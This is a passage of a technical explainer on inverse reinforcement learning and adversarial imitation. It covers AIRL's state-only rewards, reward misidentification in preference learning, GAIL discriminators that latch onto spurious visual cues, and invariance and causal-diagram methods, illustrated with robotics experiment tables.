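Only $f$ has to be learned, because $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability that the learner's policy takes the action, is already known. When training succeeds, $D$ is still one half everywhere, but this now means that $e^f$ equals the expert's probability of taking the action. So $f$ still distinguishes good actions from bad ones after the discriminator can no longer separate the expert's actions from the learner's.

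By itself this isn't enough. A reward equal to the logarithm of the expert's action probability is the expert's policy in another form. It rewards whatever was right under the training dynamics. In the three-weight example, it would reward going on a clear road and braking at a pedestrian, without separating the weight on progress from the weights on the light and the pedestrian.

AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward and a shaping term:

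$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma\,h(s')-h(s)$$

The function $g$ depends only on the current state, so it can't reward an action directly, while $h$ acts as a potential and accounts for the shaping. To reuse the reward elsewhere, the learner keeps $g$ and discards $h$. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the dynamics meet a further condition, then a state-only reward that explains the expert's behavior equals the true one up to a constant. That reward would then produce the right policy under any dynamics.

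The first test used randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward when the reward it learned could depend only on the state. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward, and a policy optimized for it under new dynamics did little better than acting at random.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* then tested two tasks with continuous movement. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the researchers moved the wall so that the way around it was on the right instead of the left. In the other, a four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The table gives the paper's average results over five runs, where higher is better.

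| What the learner carried over | Maze | Disabled robot |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward did almost as well as the true one in the maze. With rewards that depended on actions, the point followed its old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown, but it scored less than half as much as it did with the true reward.

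Restricting the reward to states can reduce performance when the environment stays the same. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions, about the same as the expert, but only 892 with a state-only reward. A state-only reward can't directly penalize actions themselves, such as those that use a lot of energy.

AIRL may or may not handle the dead bulb. Even with actions removed, the reward can still depend on the lamp, because a lit lamp is part of the state. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it also requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. While the bulb works, no state leads to a car with its brakes on and its lamp dark, so that state isn't linked to any other. The training environment therefore provides no information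 about that state's value, and the value that $g$ gives it depends on how the network generalizes.

The maze was easier in this respect because moving the wall changed which routes were open but not where the goal was, and the demonstrations had already shown the point reaching the goal. For the lamp, someone has to either know that it doesn't matter and leave it out of the reward's inputs, or record the driver in a car with a burned-out bulb.

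## Experiments in which learned rewards rely on the wrong features

A reward based on the dashboard light does no harm while the bulb works, partly because the driver in that example has only two options and both appear in the recordings. A robot arm can make many movements that no recording contains. A learned reward may rank all the recorded behavior correctly and still give its highest score to one of those other movements. A policy trained on that reward then fails even in the environment where the data was collected. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases where the learned reward predicts held-out data well but a policy that optimizes it scores poorly on the true reward.

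These experiments used rewards learned from preferences rather than demonstrations, so their results apply to demonstrations only by analogy. The preferences were also synthetic, generated by a program that compared the clips using the true reward.

### How to recognize a misidentified reward

A bad policy doesn't prove that the reward behind it is wrong. The reward model may have had too little data or capacity, or reinforcement learning may have failed to optimize a perfectly good reward. Tien and colleagues check for both. High accuracy on held-out comparisons rules out a reward model that simply didn't learn. They then train one policy $\hat\pi$ on the learned reward $\hat R$ and another policy $\pi^*$ on the true reward $R$, and score both policies by both rewards. The reward is at fault if

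$$R(\hat\pi)<R(\pi^*)\quad\text{but}\quad \hat R(\hat\pi)>\hat R(\pi^*)$$

If reinforcement learning had merely failed, the learned reward would give $\pi^*$ the higher score.

For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward, then recorded runs in which it took random actions on between 0% and 100% of its steps. The largest dataset has 324 runs, or 52,326 pairs, and the researchers used the true reward to label the better run in each pair. Another 60 runs gave 1,770 pairs for testing. They trained a small neural network to predict the reward by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the training pairs, then trained each policy for a million steps.

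In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. All three tasks are simulated, and the figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Policy trained on | Success | Score by learned reward | Score by true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
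| Reacher | 96.6% | learned reward | 10.0% | 45.0 | −42.7 |
| | | true reward | 82.7% | 3.4 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | learned reward | 60.3% | 277.2 | −27.4 |
| | | true reward | 99.0% | 124.0 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | learned reward | 1.3% | 16.6 | −47.2 |
| | | true reward | 97.0% | 10.3 | 248.4 |

In every task, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score. The effect of more data depended on the task. As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 5.7% to 60.3%, but in Itch Scratching it never exceeded 1.3%. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10% while the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In a fourth task, Lunar Lander, the learned rewards were also misidentified with every amount of data.

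HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, was an exception. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward again favored the worse policy. With 52,326 comparisons, it scored the expert higher, giving it 816 points and the policy trained on the learned reward 191. The trained policy earned only 1,237 by the true reward, compared with the expert's 3,447, so this time the poor result came from reinforcement learning rather than the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute the difference to how simple the true reward is. It depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input.

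### A spinning arm and a spoon behind the head

In Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun it very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below an arm that reached the target, but ranked a folded, spinning arm above both. High-reward states in the training data tended slightly to have high joint speeds, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight.

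A hypothetical example shows how such a small error can dominate a learned reward. Suppose the true reward is minus the distance to the target in centimeters, which varies from 0 to 20, and the learned reward also adds 0.1 for each unit of speed. In the recordings, speed varies from 0 to 5, so this term adds at most 0.5. If distance and speed vary evenly and independently, the learned reward ranks about 99% of pairs correctly. But an optimizer can spin the arm at speed 300, which adds 30 to the learned reward. The arm then scores 10 even when it is 20 cm from the target, while an arm resting on the target scores 0.

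The reward model for the feeding task failed in a different way. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth in any direction, but in nearly all the training runs the spoon stayed in front of the patient's face. In those runs, moving the spoon toward the back of the head also moved it toward the mouth. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them, so its score kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth. The policy pushed the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

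The reward for Itch Scratching contained the same mistake about direction. It also gave weight to the commands for two of the robot's joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch without scratching it.

Only some of this is causal confusion in the ordinary sense. In Reacher, joint speed is a nuisance feature because the true reward depends only on the tip's distance from the target and the effort of the joints. The Feeding reward, however, should depend on the spoon's position, but the model learned the wrong relationship between position and reward where it had almost no data. Training on runs that approach the mouth from behind should correct this without a causal graph.

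### Whether more information hurts here too

The policies cloned in the 2019 experiments did worse when their input included the previous action. Extra inputs also harmed the reward model in Reacher. Joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates play no part in the true reward, and the policy trained on the learned reward did much better when Tien and colleagues removed them all from the model's input. Its performance fell almost linearly as they left more of these features in. Removing the features also raised the reward model's held-out accuracy slightly, so held-out accuracy weakly favored the better model. In Pong, by contrast, the previous action had lowered the clone's validation loss, so validation loss favored the worse policy.

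(Reward models for language models may have similar nuisance inputs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names response length and stylistic bias as features that can affect the learned reward without affecting the true one. This is again evidence from preferences.)

Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, because the main error concerned an input that the reward needed. Hiding relevant inputs was disastrous. With all of them visible, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 97.3% of trials. When the reward model could no longer observe the food, success fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it. (The 97.3% is far above the 60.3% in the main comparison, so the two runs must have differed in something besides visibility, perhaps the size of the reward network.)

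A policy trained on the true reward without those observations still succeeded in 99.0% of trials. It didn't need to observe the food because the reward it received during training already reflected what happened to the food. A reward model has no such signal. If it can't observe the food, it can't distinguish a careful movement from one that spills, and it puts too much weight on whatever it can observe. Inferring a reward can therefore require more information than acting on one, and a designer who removes every input the policy can do without may remove something the reward depends on.

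Itch Scratching needed a different kind of extra input, one showing whether a scratch had just taken place. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the itch, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model already had all the measurements needed to determine this. Tien and colleagues gave it more data and a larger network, removed the irrelevant inputs and used error-free preferences, but the policy still didn't learn to scratch. Performance rose sharply once they added the new input. They suspect that the network learns simple correlations that involve a few variables and hold throughout a run, rather than a rule that combines many variables, each of which matters only in certain circumstances.

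### Why a more accurate reward can be a worse one

People make mistakes when they compare runs, so Tien and colleagues also simulated imperfect judges. One chose the better run with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model rather than every time. Others gave less weight to what happened early in a run, skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, or answered wrongly 10% of the time. The reward models' held-out accuracy stayed high, but the policies trained on them became much worse. The Bradley-Terry judge mislabeled under 3% of the pairs, and its reward model was at least as accurate on held-out pairs as the one trained on error-free labels. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models that had trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

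Larger reward networks did not reliably fix the problem. Only Feeding, with the most data, improved steadily as the network grew. In Reacher, performance first rose and then fell below that of the smallest network.

One explanation is that a learned reward can move closer to the true reward on its training data while moving away from it elsewhere. To check this, the researchers used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions and ignores differences, such as shaping, that never affect the best policy. This distance depends on the states and actions used for the comparison, so the table gives the distance from the true reward both on the learned reward's training data and on the data that policies produced while optimizing the learned reward.

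| What differed | Reward model | Reward's training data | Data from optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | smaller | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| | larger | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Judge, in Feeding | error-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| | Bradley-Terry | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Inputs, in Feeding | all relevant ones visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| | some hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

When rewards differ in network size or in the judge, the one closer to the true reward on the training data is farther from it on the states the optimizer reaches. The differences between judges are only about 0.03 over three seeds, so that reversal is weak evidence by itself. The reversal for network size is clearer. Missing inputs are easier to detect, because the reward learned without observations of the food was already far from the true reward on its own training data. However, EPIC requires the true reward, so nobody could use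 it this way outside an experiment.

### A penalty and fifty rounds of new preferences

Tien and colleagues tried to reduce misidentification by penalizing the policy for leaving the reward's training data, but the problem got worse. They trained a classifier to distinguish the training data from the data that policies produced during optimization, and used it to estimate how far the two had drifted apart. They subtracted this estimate from the learned reward at four strengths from 0.01 to 10, none of which helped. The classifier stayed fixed while the policy trained, so the policy could find behavior that the classifier did not flag as unusual and that the reward model overrated. Tien and colleagues think a different form of penalty might still work.

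They also collected new preferences during training. In each round they recorded ten runs of the latest policy, compared those runs with one another and with the original ones, and briefly retrained the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was very low but the policies were still poor. A shortage of new comparisons can't easily explain this. Even with the largest original dataset, each round adds about 3,300 pairs, so the new pairs would outnumber the old ones by round 16.

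This last experiment matters most for demonstrations, because maximum-entropy IRL has a similar correction built in. If its current reward makes the arm spin and the expert's arm doesn't spin, the next update lowers the weight on spinning. IRL should therefore avoid the spinning arm, while a preference learner that never compares its own policy's runs gets no such correction. But the new comparisons in this experiment should have removed the spin too, since the true reward ranks a spinning arm below one that reaches its target, and they didn't. Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and don't explain why it failed, but it is a reason to doubt that correcting a reward on the learner's own behavior always works in practice.

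### Discriminators that recognize the recording

The best-known evidence from demonstrations concerns GAIL, whose discriminator supplies the reward. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained the discriminator on single camera frames of simulated robot arms, without actions, using 100 human demonstrations for each task.

In one task, the robot had to lift a red block. A second version of the task added irrelevant blue and green blocks. Behavioral cloning did about as well with the extra blocks as without them, but GAIL did worse. A variant of GAIL that cut training runs short once they seemed to succeed scored about 165 out of a possible 200 on the original task, but only about 30 with the extra blocks.

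The discriminator had memorized the blocks' starting positions in the 100 demonstrations, so it could recognize the expert's frames perfectly without any information about what the robot did. Żołna and colleagues tested this explanation by starting the robot's training runs from those same positions, so that the positions no longer distinguished the robot's frames from the expert's. GAIL then did much better, although the final evaluation still used new positions.

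They also recorded 25 more demonstrations. The discriminator scored its training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below 0.5, so it classed new expert behavior as the robot's. A test on held-out demonstrations would therefore have exposed the problem. The problem is ordinary overfitting, not reward misidentification as Tien and colleagues define it, although both involve irrelevant features.

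In another experiment, which more closely resembles the brake light example, they changed the gripper's color in the demonstrations, as if the robot's appearance had changed since the recording. GAIL's performance dropped, even though the images' brightness and color were randomly varied during training. New demonstrations with the same gripper would show the same color, so the discriminator could do well on held-out demonstrations while using a cue unrelated to lifting.

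Such cues become more important as the policy improves. Suppose a frame contains some evidence of behavior and an unrelated cue, and the two are independent. The best possible discriminator $D$ then adds the evidence from each:

$$\log\frac{D}{1-D}=\log\frac{\rho_E(\text{behavior})}{\rho_\pi(\text{behavior})}+\log\frac{\rho_E(\text{cue})}{\rho_\pi(\text{cue})}$$

Here $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the frequencies in the expert's data and the policy's data. As the policy behaves more like the expert, the first term shrinks toward zero, but the second stays the same if the policy cannot control the cue.

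Adding a constant to the reward for every frame need not affect what the policy learns. But these experiments used the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which flattens out when $D$ is close to zero. Suppose behavior contributes between −2 (bad) and +2 (good) to the discriminator's logit. Without a cue, the reward runs from 0.13 to 2.13. If the cue subtracts 10 from the logit, the reward runs from about 0.00001 to 0.0003, so good behavior adds almost nothing to it. And if the discriminator already separates the two datasets perfectly, learning about behavior would do little to reduce its loss.

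The robot therefore loses the signal that would have taught it the task. It doesn't pursue the cue the way the arm in Reacher pursued speed. Żołna and colleagues simulated the extreme case with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every frame from the robot. On the plain task, the robot still scored about half as much as with their improved method, presumably because its training data included the demonstrations. With the extra blocks, it scored less than 5 points.

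The improved method, TRAIL, penalizes the discriminator for distinguishing the first ten frames of the expert's runs from the first ten of the robot's, when the robot has hardly begun the task. TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks.

### Why the previous action did not mislead GAIL

These failures are compatible with the 2019 result on Hopper, where adding the previous action to the input made no significant difference to GAIL. This is because a clone relies on whatever predicts the action within the expert's recordings, while GAIL's discriminator relies on whatever separates those recordings from the policy's own runs.

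| Cue | Helps predict the expert's action | Policy reproduces it by acting like the expert | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action, in Hopper | yes | yes | worse | no significant change |
| Starting positions of extra blocks | no | no | about the same | much worse |
| Color of the gripper | no | no | about the same | worse |

Once a policy acts as the expert does, its previous actions look like the expert's too, so the discriminator can't use them to tell the two apart. The same is true of the dashboard light, which comes on whenever the learner brakes. But the policy can't control where the blocks start or what color the gripper is, so the discriminator can still use those differences however well the policy behaves. GAIL should therefore cope with cues that follow from the policy's own actions, but not with irrelevant features in general.

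The type of input also matters. Hopper's state is a short list of numbers describing the robot, with no background or extra objects. GAIL's failure to do better than chance in the 2019 Atari games might have had the same cause as its failure with the extra blocks, but the published results don't establish this. Later studies of imitation from images use even harder distractions. *SeMAIL* (2023), for example, uses videos of driving cars as moving backgrounds for simulated robots.

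### Discriminators that see only a few numbers

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) argue in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* that the problem can occur without images. Whenever an irrelevant feature separates the expert's data from the policy's data more easily than behavior does, the policy gets its training signal from that feature and can drift toward states where nothing useful happens. In their first experiment, the state contains only the positions of an agent and its target. The experts reach the target through different intermediate goals, which a discriminator might mistake for part of the task.

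They report that a penalty on features whose meaning varies between sources consistently helps, but in their own figures it beats ordinary training in only 16 of 32 combinations of settings. The gains were larger on simulated robots. In Ant, GAIL's average score rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, although the scores varied widely. Nobody had planted a misleading feature in those tasks or identified one afterwards, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that the discriminator had been relying on one.

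Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, looked more closely at what a discriminator had learned. Their robot plays Klask, a table game in which each player moves a peg from below the board to hit a ball into a goal. The state consists of 12 numbers. In situations taken from expert play, they changed only the distance between peg and ball. The discriminator's output rose steadily as the peg came closer, which is a sensible pattern to reward, but only from 0.50 to 0.52. The policy trained on this signal drifted to the center and played passively.

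They warn that the discriminator may have used the size of the actions instead, which would be a spurious cue. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 meters per second, while the policy's were at the limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. A threshold on action size would therefore have been right almost always, but the discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time. They stopped training the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's data passed 75%, which may have kept it from learning the threshold. The experiment is good evidence that a discriminator can learn a relevant feature and still provide a useless reward, but weaker evidence that discriminators rely on irrelevant features.

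A discriminator can also separate expert data from agent data perfectly without any identifiable cue. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) attributes poor results in adversarial imitation partly to discriminators that separate the two datasets too easily and partly to rewards that keep changing as the discriminator trains. High discriminator accuracy in a failed GAIL run therefore doesn't prove that the discriminator relied on the wrong feature. The experiment with matched block positions is more convincing because performance recovered after one particular cue was removed.

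### Irrelevant inputs in an inferred reward

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) provides evidence about rewards meant for reuse, unlike GAIL's discriminator, which changes throughout training and isn't meant to be kept. It learns these rewards from demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL. A robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as to stay away from the laptop. The state consists of 19 numbers, only some of which matter for any one instruction.

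The researchers tested whether a learned reward depended on irrelevant numbers in its input by adding random noise to those numbers and measuring how much the reward changed. In tests on a physical robot arm, a reward model that received the instruction only as an extra input changed significantly more than one whose training penalized any response to the irrelevant numbers. The researchers also used each model to choose from a set of recorded trajectories, and measured how far its choice fell short of the best one by the true reward. The penalized model's shortfall was 59.4% smaller than the first model's when it had a correct list of the irrelevant numbers, and 44.8% smaller when a language model had guessed the list.

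These results show that irrelevant inputs can distort a reward inferred from demonstrations. The test is much milder than the one for reward misidentification, because each reward was used only to select among recorded trajectories and so could not lead to behavior like a spinning arm. The unpenalized reward also ranked held-out trajectories less accurately, so ordinary validation gave some sign of the problem.

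## Reward models built to ignore irrelevant features

Masked IRL makes a reward less sensitive to irrelevant inputs, but a person or a language model first has to list those inputs. Behavioral cloning can avoid the need for a list by training a graph-conditioned policy to act under every choice of inputs, then using a few dozen trial runs to find which choice works. The same design can represent rewards, but trial runs provide much less information about them.

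### One reward for every graph

Let $X$ describe the outcome of an action, with one entry per feature, and let $G$ be a list of zeros and ones that marks the features the reward may use. A graph-conditioned reward is then

$$r_G(X)=f_\phi\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big)$$

Training would work as it does for the policy, except that the network $f_\phi$ would learn to make the driver's choices probable under the maximum-entropy model.

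The example of the driver with three weights shows why this doesn't determine which reward is right. Progress adds $m$ to the reward, a lit lamp adds $l$, and going toward a pedestrian subtracts $c$. Suppose the road is clear in half the recorded decisions and a pedestrian is ahead in the other half. The table gives the best fit for each graph. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the driver's choice, so lower is better.

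| Features in the graph | Best-fitting weights | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| progress, pedestrian | $m=2.94$, $c=5.89$ | 0.199 |
| light, pedestrian | $l=-2.94$, $c=5.89$ | 0.199 |
| progress, light, pedestrian | any with $m-l=2.94$, $c=5.89$ | 0.199 |
| pedestrian | $c=2.94$ | 0.446 |
| any graph without the pedestrian | going and braking worth the same | 0.693 |

Fit to the demonstrations rules out five of the eight graphs. A preference for fewer features would also eliminate the graph with all three, leaving two tied. In one, the driver wants to make progress, and in the other, to keep the lamp off.

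A search like the one de Haan and colleagues used for policies would not distinguish the two rewards either, even if the learner had the true return. While the bulb works, both rewards produce the same driving, so the return is the same for both graphs.

Even the right mask would leave some errors, because a mask selects the reward model's inputs but doesn't determine how the reward depends on them. The feeding robot's reward used the signed difference between spoon and mouth when it should have used the distance. A mask would not fix this error even if it kept the spoon's position, and removing that position would make the reward worse.

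A reward model also has to keep different features than a cloned policy does. For a policy, $G$ should mark the causes of the expert's action. In the crosswind example, those causes include the wind but not the car's position in the lane, which is the only feature the reward depends on. Scoring graphs by how well they predict the steering would therefore select the wrong graph for the reward. To find the right features, the learner needs information that a single driver's recordings don't contain.

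### Differences between demonstrators

Demonstrations from a second driver may help identify which features are irrelevant. If several experts perform the same task in different ways, what they have in common is more likely to be part of the task than any one expert's habits are. Ovinnikov and colleagues use this idea to design a training penalty for inverse reinforcement learning.

The method starts from a causal graph of a single transition: a state, an action and the next state. A node $O$ indicates whether the transition is of expert quality, and in the maximum-entropy model the probability that it is grows in proportion to the exponential of the reward. Another node, $E$, identifies the expert who supplied the data, and a hidden variable may change with $E$. The criteria for a good transition should not depend on who made it, so the learned reward should not exploit any non-causal path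 between $E$ and $O$.

Pooling the demonstrations can make the learned reward depend on an irrelevant feature. Suppose one taxi driver contributes most of the recordings and always takes the river road. The pooled data then contain many expert transitions along the river, and a reward model fitted to them may assign high reward to being near the river.

Leaving actions out of the reward may make it more sensitive to differences between experts. The next state depends on both the action and the particular expert's circumstances, so a learner that sees the next state without the action may pick up which expert it came from. This complicates the case for state-only rewards in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL).

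The method's main assumption is that differences between experts act like interventions on the process that generates the trajectories. Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest this would hold if the experts worked under different dynamics, had different distributions of starting states, or each had their own preferences on top of a shared goal. They focus on personal preferences and assume that every expert still performs the task near-optimally.

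The penalty comes from invariant risk minimization, a method for supervised learning that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It looks for features on which one and the same predictor is the best choice for every source of data. To check this, it multiplies the predictor by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and asks whether a small change in $w$ would reduce the loss on the data from source $e$. If it would, the features relate to the target differently in that source. The penalty for each source is the squared slope of its loss $\mathcal{L}^e$, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$:

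$$\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w}\,\mathcal{L}^e(w\cdot\varphi)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2$$

Here $\varphi$ stands for the features, which a neural network learns. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, Ovinnikov and colleagues show that the squared slope becomes the squared gap between one expert's average features and the averages that the model expects:

$$\Big\|\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert }e}[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\varphi]\Big\|^2$$

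Ordinary fitting closes this gap only for the pooled data. Suppose two taxi drivers contribute equally many trips and always reach the destination, but one takes the river road on 80% of trips and the other on 20%. A model that takes it on 50% of trips matches the pooled average. The gaps for the two drivers are 0.3 and −0.3, which cancel in the pooled fit, but each adds 0.09 to the penalty. Reaching the destination adds nothing, because both drivers always do it. A stronger penalty therefore pushes the network toward features that reflect reaching the destination and away from features that reflect taking the river road.

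### Whether the penalized rewards transfer

Ovinnikov and colleagues first tried the penalty in a small grid, where an agent had to travel from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups of experts took different routes, and one group supplied most of the trajectories (the text gives 40, 10 and 1 for the groups, but a figure caption gives 400, 25 and 3). The reward learned without the penalty overfitted to the recorded routes, while the penalized reward reflected all the routes. In a second grid, five groups crossed from left to right along separate paths, and only the penalized reward captured their common aim of moving right.

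These comparisons are based on pictures of the rewards. Ovinnikov and colleagues expect the penalized reward to be easier to reuse if someone adds obstacles to the grid, but they didn't test this in the experiment.

They tested reward reuse on five simulated walking and running robots. They learned a reward with AIRL, changed each robot's physical properties, and trained a new policy from scratch on that reward. The table shows scores under the true reward after random changes to body mass. The middle column gives results for a standard smoothness penalty, which keeps the reward from changing too sharply as its input changes and does not depend on who supplied the data.

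| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty improved the score for every robot, and changes to friction, joint range and motor range gave broadly similar results. The penalty made no significant difference to policies trained alongside the discriminator in the original simulation.

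The penalty also helped when the researchers froze GAIL's discriminator and used it as a reward, though scores after changes to body mass ranged only from 230 to 2,637.

It is less clear that the gains come from removing experts' personal preferences, because each robot's demonstrations came from a single trained policy rather than from experts with different preferences. The researchers used ten trajectories per robot and added random noise to about 30% of the policy's actions. The smoothness penalty produced most of the improvement for Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, which suggests that the unpenalized reward networks had overfitted to the ten trajectories. The invariance penalty has a clearer advantage for Ant and Humanoid, but the scores for Ant vary so much between runs that the difference there could be due to chance.

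Choosing $\lambda$ is also a problem. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 100 and reported the ones that performed best on each robot, as measured by the true reward. Someone inferring a reward because the true one is unknown could not choose $\lambda$ this way. Ovinnikov and colleagues name the lack of an automatic way to set $\lambda$ as the method's main limitation.

### What all the experts share

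Comparing experts can reveal only what differs between them. Suppose a thousand drivers like the one with three weights, some cautious and some hurried, all have cars with working bulbs. At every decision, the car either makes progress or lights the lamp, so each driver's share of decisions with the lamp lit is one minus the share with progress. If a driver makes progress 10 percentage points more often than the model predicts, the lamp is lit 10 points less often than predicted. The penalty squares these gaps, so it treats the two features identically.

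The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Suppose only one of three drivers leaves extra room for cyclists, because the other two don't think of it. The penalty applies to the extra room just as it does to a personal habit like taking the river road, and a strong enough penalty removes it from the reward. Agreement among demonstrators is evidence about the task only if they all understand it equally well. Ovinnikov and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that features chosen for invariance tend to be overly conservative.

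### A causal diagram drawn in advance

Another approach asks someone to draw the causal diagram before training starts. The backdoor condition then determines which inputs the learner may use. In causal GAIL, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, both the policy and the discriminator receive only those inputs. Writing $z_t$ for the permitted inputs at step $t$ and $x_t$ for the action, Tagor and colleagues give its objective as

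$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D(z_t,x_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log\big(1-D(z_t,x_t)\big)\big]$$

This is ordinary GAIL with different inputs. If the diagram excludes a gripper's color, the discriminator can't use it to recognize the expert.

Tagor and colleagues found that causal GAIL works poorly on long tasks. The robot has to find its way to the goal by exploring before the discriminator can give useful feedback on the later part of the route, and it collects too few complete runs. They therefore applied the same choice of inputs to two methods that reuse stored experience:

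- Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) gives every transition from the expert a reward of 1 and every transition from the learner a reward of 0, then runs standard reinforcement learning on both.
- Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn) learns a function $Q(z,x)$, the long-run value of taking action $x$ in situation $z$. The reward is implicit in this function and equals $Q(z,x)-\gamma V(z')$, where $V(z')$ is the value of the next situation.

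Both methods pass value back from later steps to earlier ones, so feedback can reach the whole of a long run.

The exact backdoor condition becomes impractical over such long runs because the number of permitted inputs grows with every step. Computing them for 2,000 steps took over four hours. Tagor and colleagues instead solve the problem for a short window and reuse the answer at every step, which takes a few seconds. They prove this is correct if no confounding influence reaches back further than the window and the causal structure is the same at every step. A slowly drifting hidden condition would violate the first requirement.

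### Four mazes with hidden disturbances

In two of the test tasks, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze in a wind that no one observes directly. The expert sees which way its own body is facing, but the learner has only a compass, and the wind deflects the needle. The robot's orientation and the wind both affect the compass reading, which affects nothing else in the diagram. The wind also makes the goal harder or easier to reach, so using the compass would link the expert's actions to the outcome by a path that isn't causal, and the backdoor condition excludes it. In the other two tasks, a humanoid robot crosses a maze during ground tremors, and the unreliable input is a vibration sensor.

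The learners trained under the same disturbances as the expert but faced different ones in the test. The table gives the percentage of successful runs. The last column shows the best result among ordinary cloning, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn, all of which received the unreliable sensor's readings.

| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best with the sensor |
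|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

In the ant mazes, excluding the compass made the difference between success and complete failure. The large humanoid maze is a poor test of any method, because even the expert succeeded in only 7% of runs. Tagor and colleagues note that SQIL and IQ-Learn depend more on good demonstrations than behavioral cloning does.

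Before the disturbances changed, the methods with and without the sensor got about the same returns, and in some cases those with the sensor seemed better. Running the policy in the original conditions would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Excluding an input can also lower the success rate. With the wind's effect on the compass reduced to 15% of its usual strength, ordinary GAIL succeeded in 80.5% of runs in the medium ant maze and causal GAIL in 76.6%. A compass with a small error is still useful, but the diagram shows only that the wind affects the compass, not by how much. In the large maze, the causal versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn still did far better than the ordinary versions at 15%.

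### A policy or a reward that can be reused

Although SQIL and IQ-Learn come from inverse reinforcement learning, these experiments tested only policies. SQIL's reward is useless in another environment because it depends on who produced a transition rather than on what happened, so a new robot would receive zero reward everywhere.

IQ-Learn's reward is more promising because it can be calculated from the learned values. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL by extracting its reward, changing the maze and training a new policy on that reward, but Tagor and colleagues did not run this test on IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn's formula also lets the reward depend directly on the action, and rewards of that kind failed to transfer in Fu and colleagues' maze test.

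Bareinboim and colleagues describe another use of inverse reinforcement learning with a known diagram. If the learner has partial knowledge of the reward's mathematical form, it may be able to find a policy that consistently outperforms the expert. The method again produces a policy, and the learner's knowledge of the reward is given in advance.

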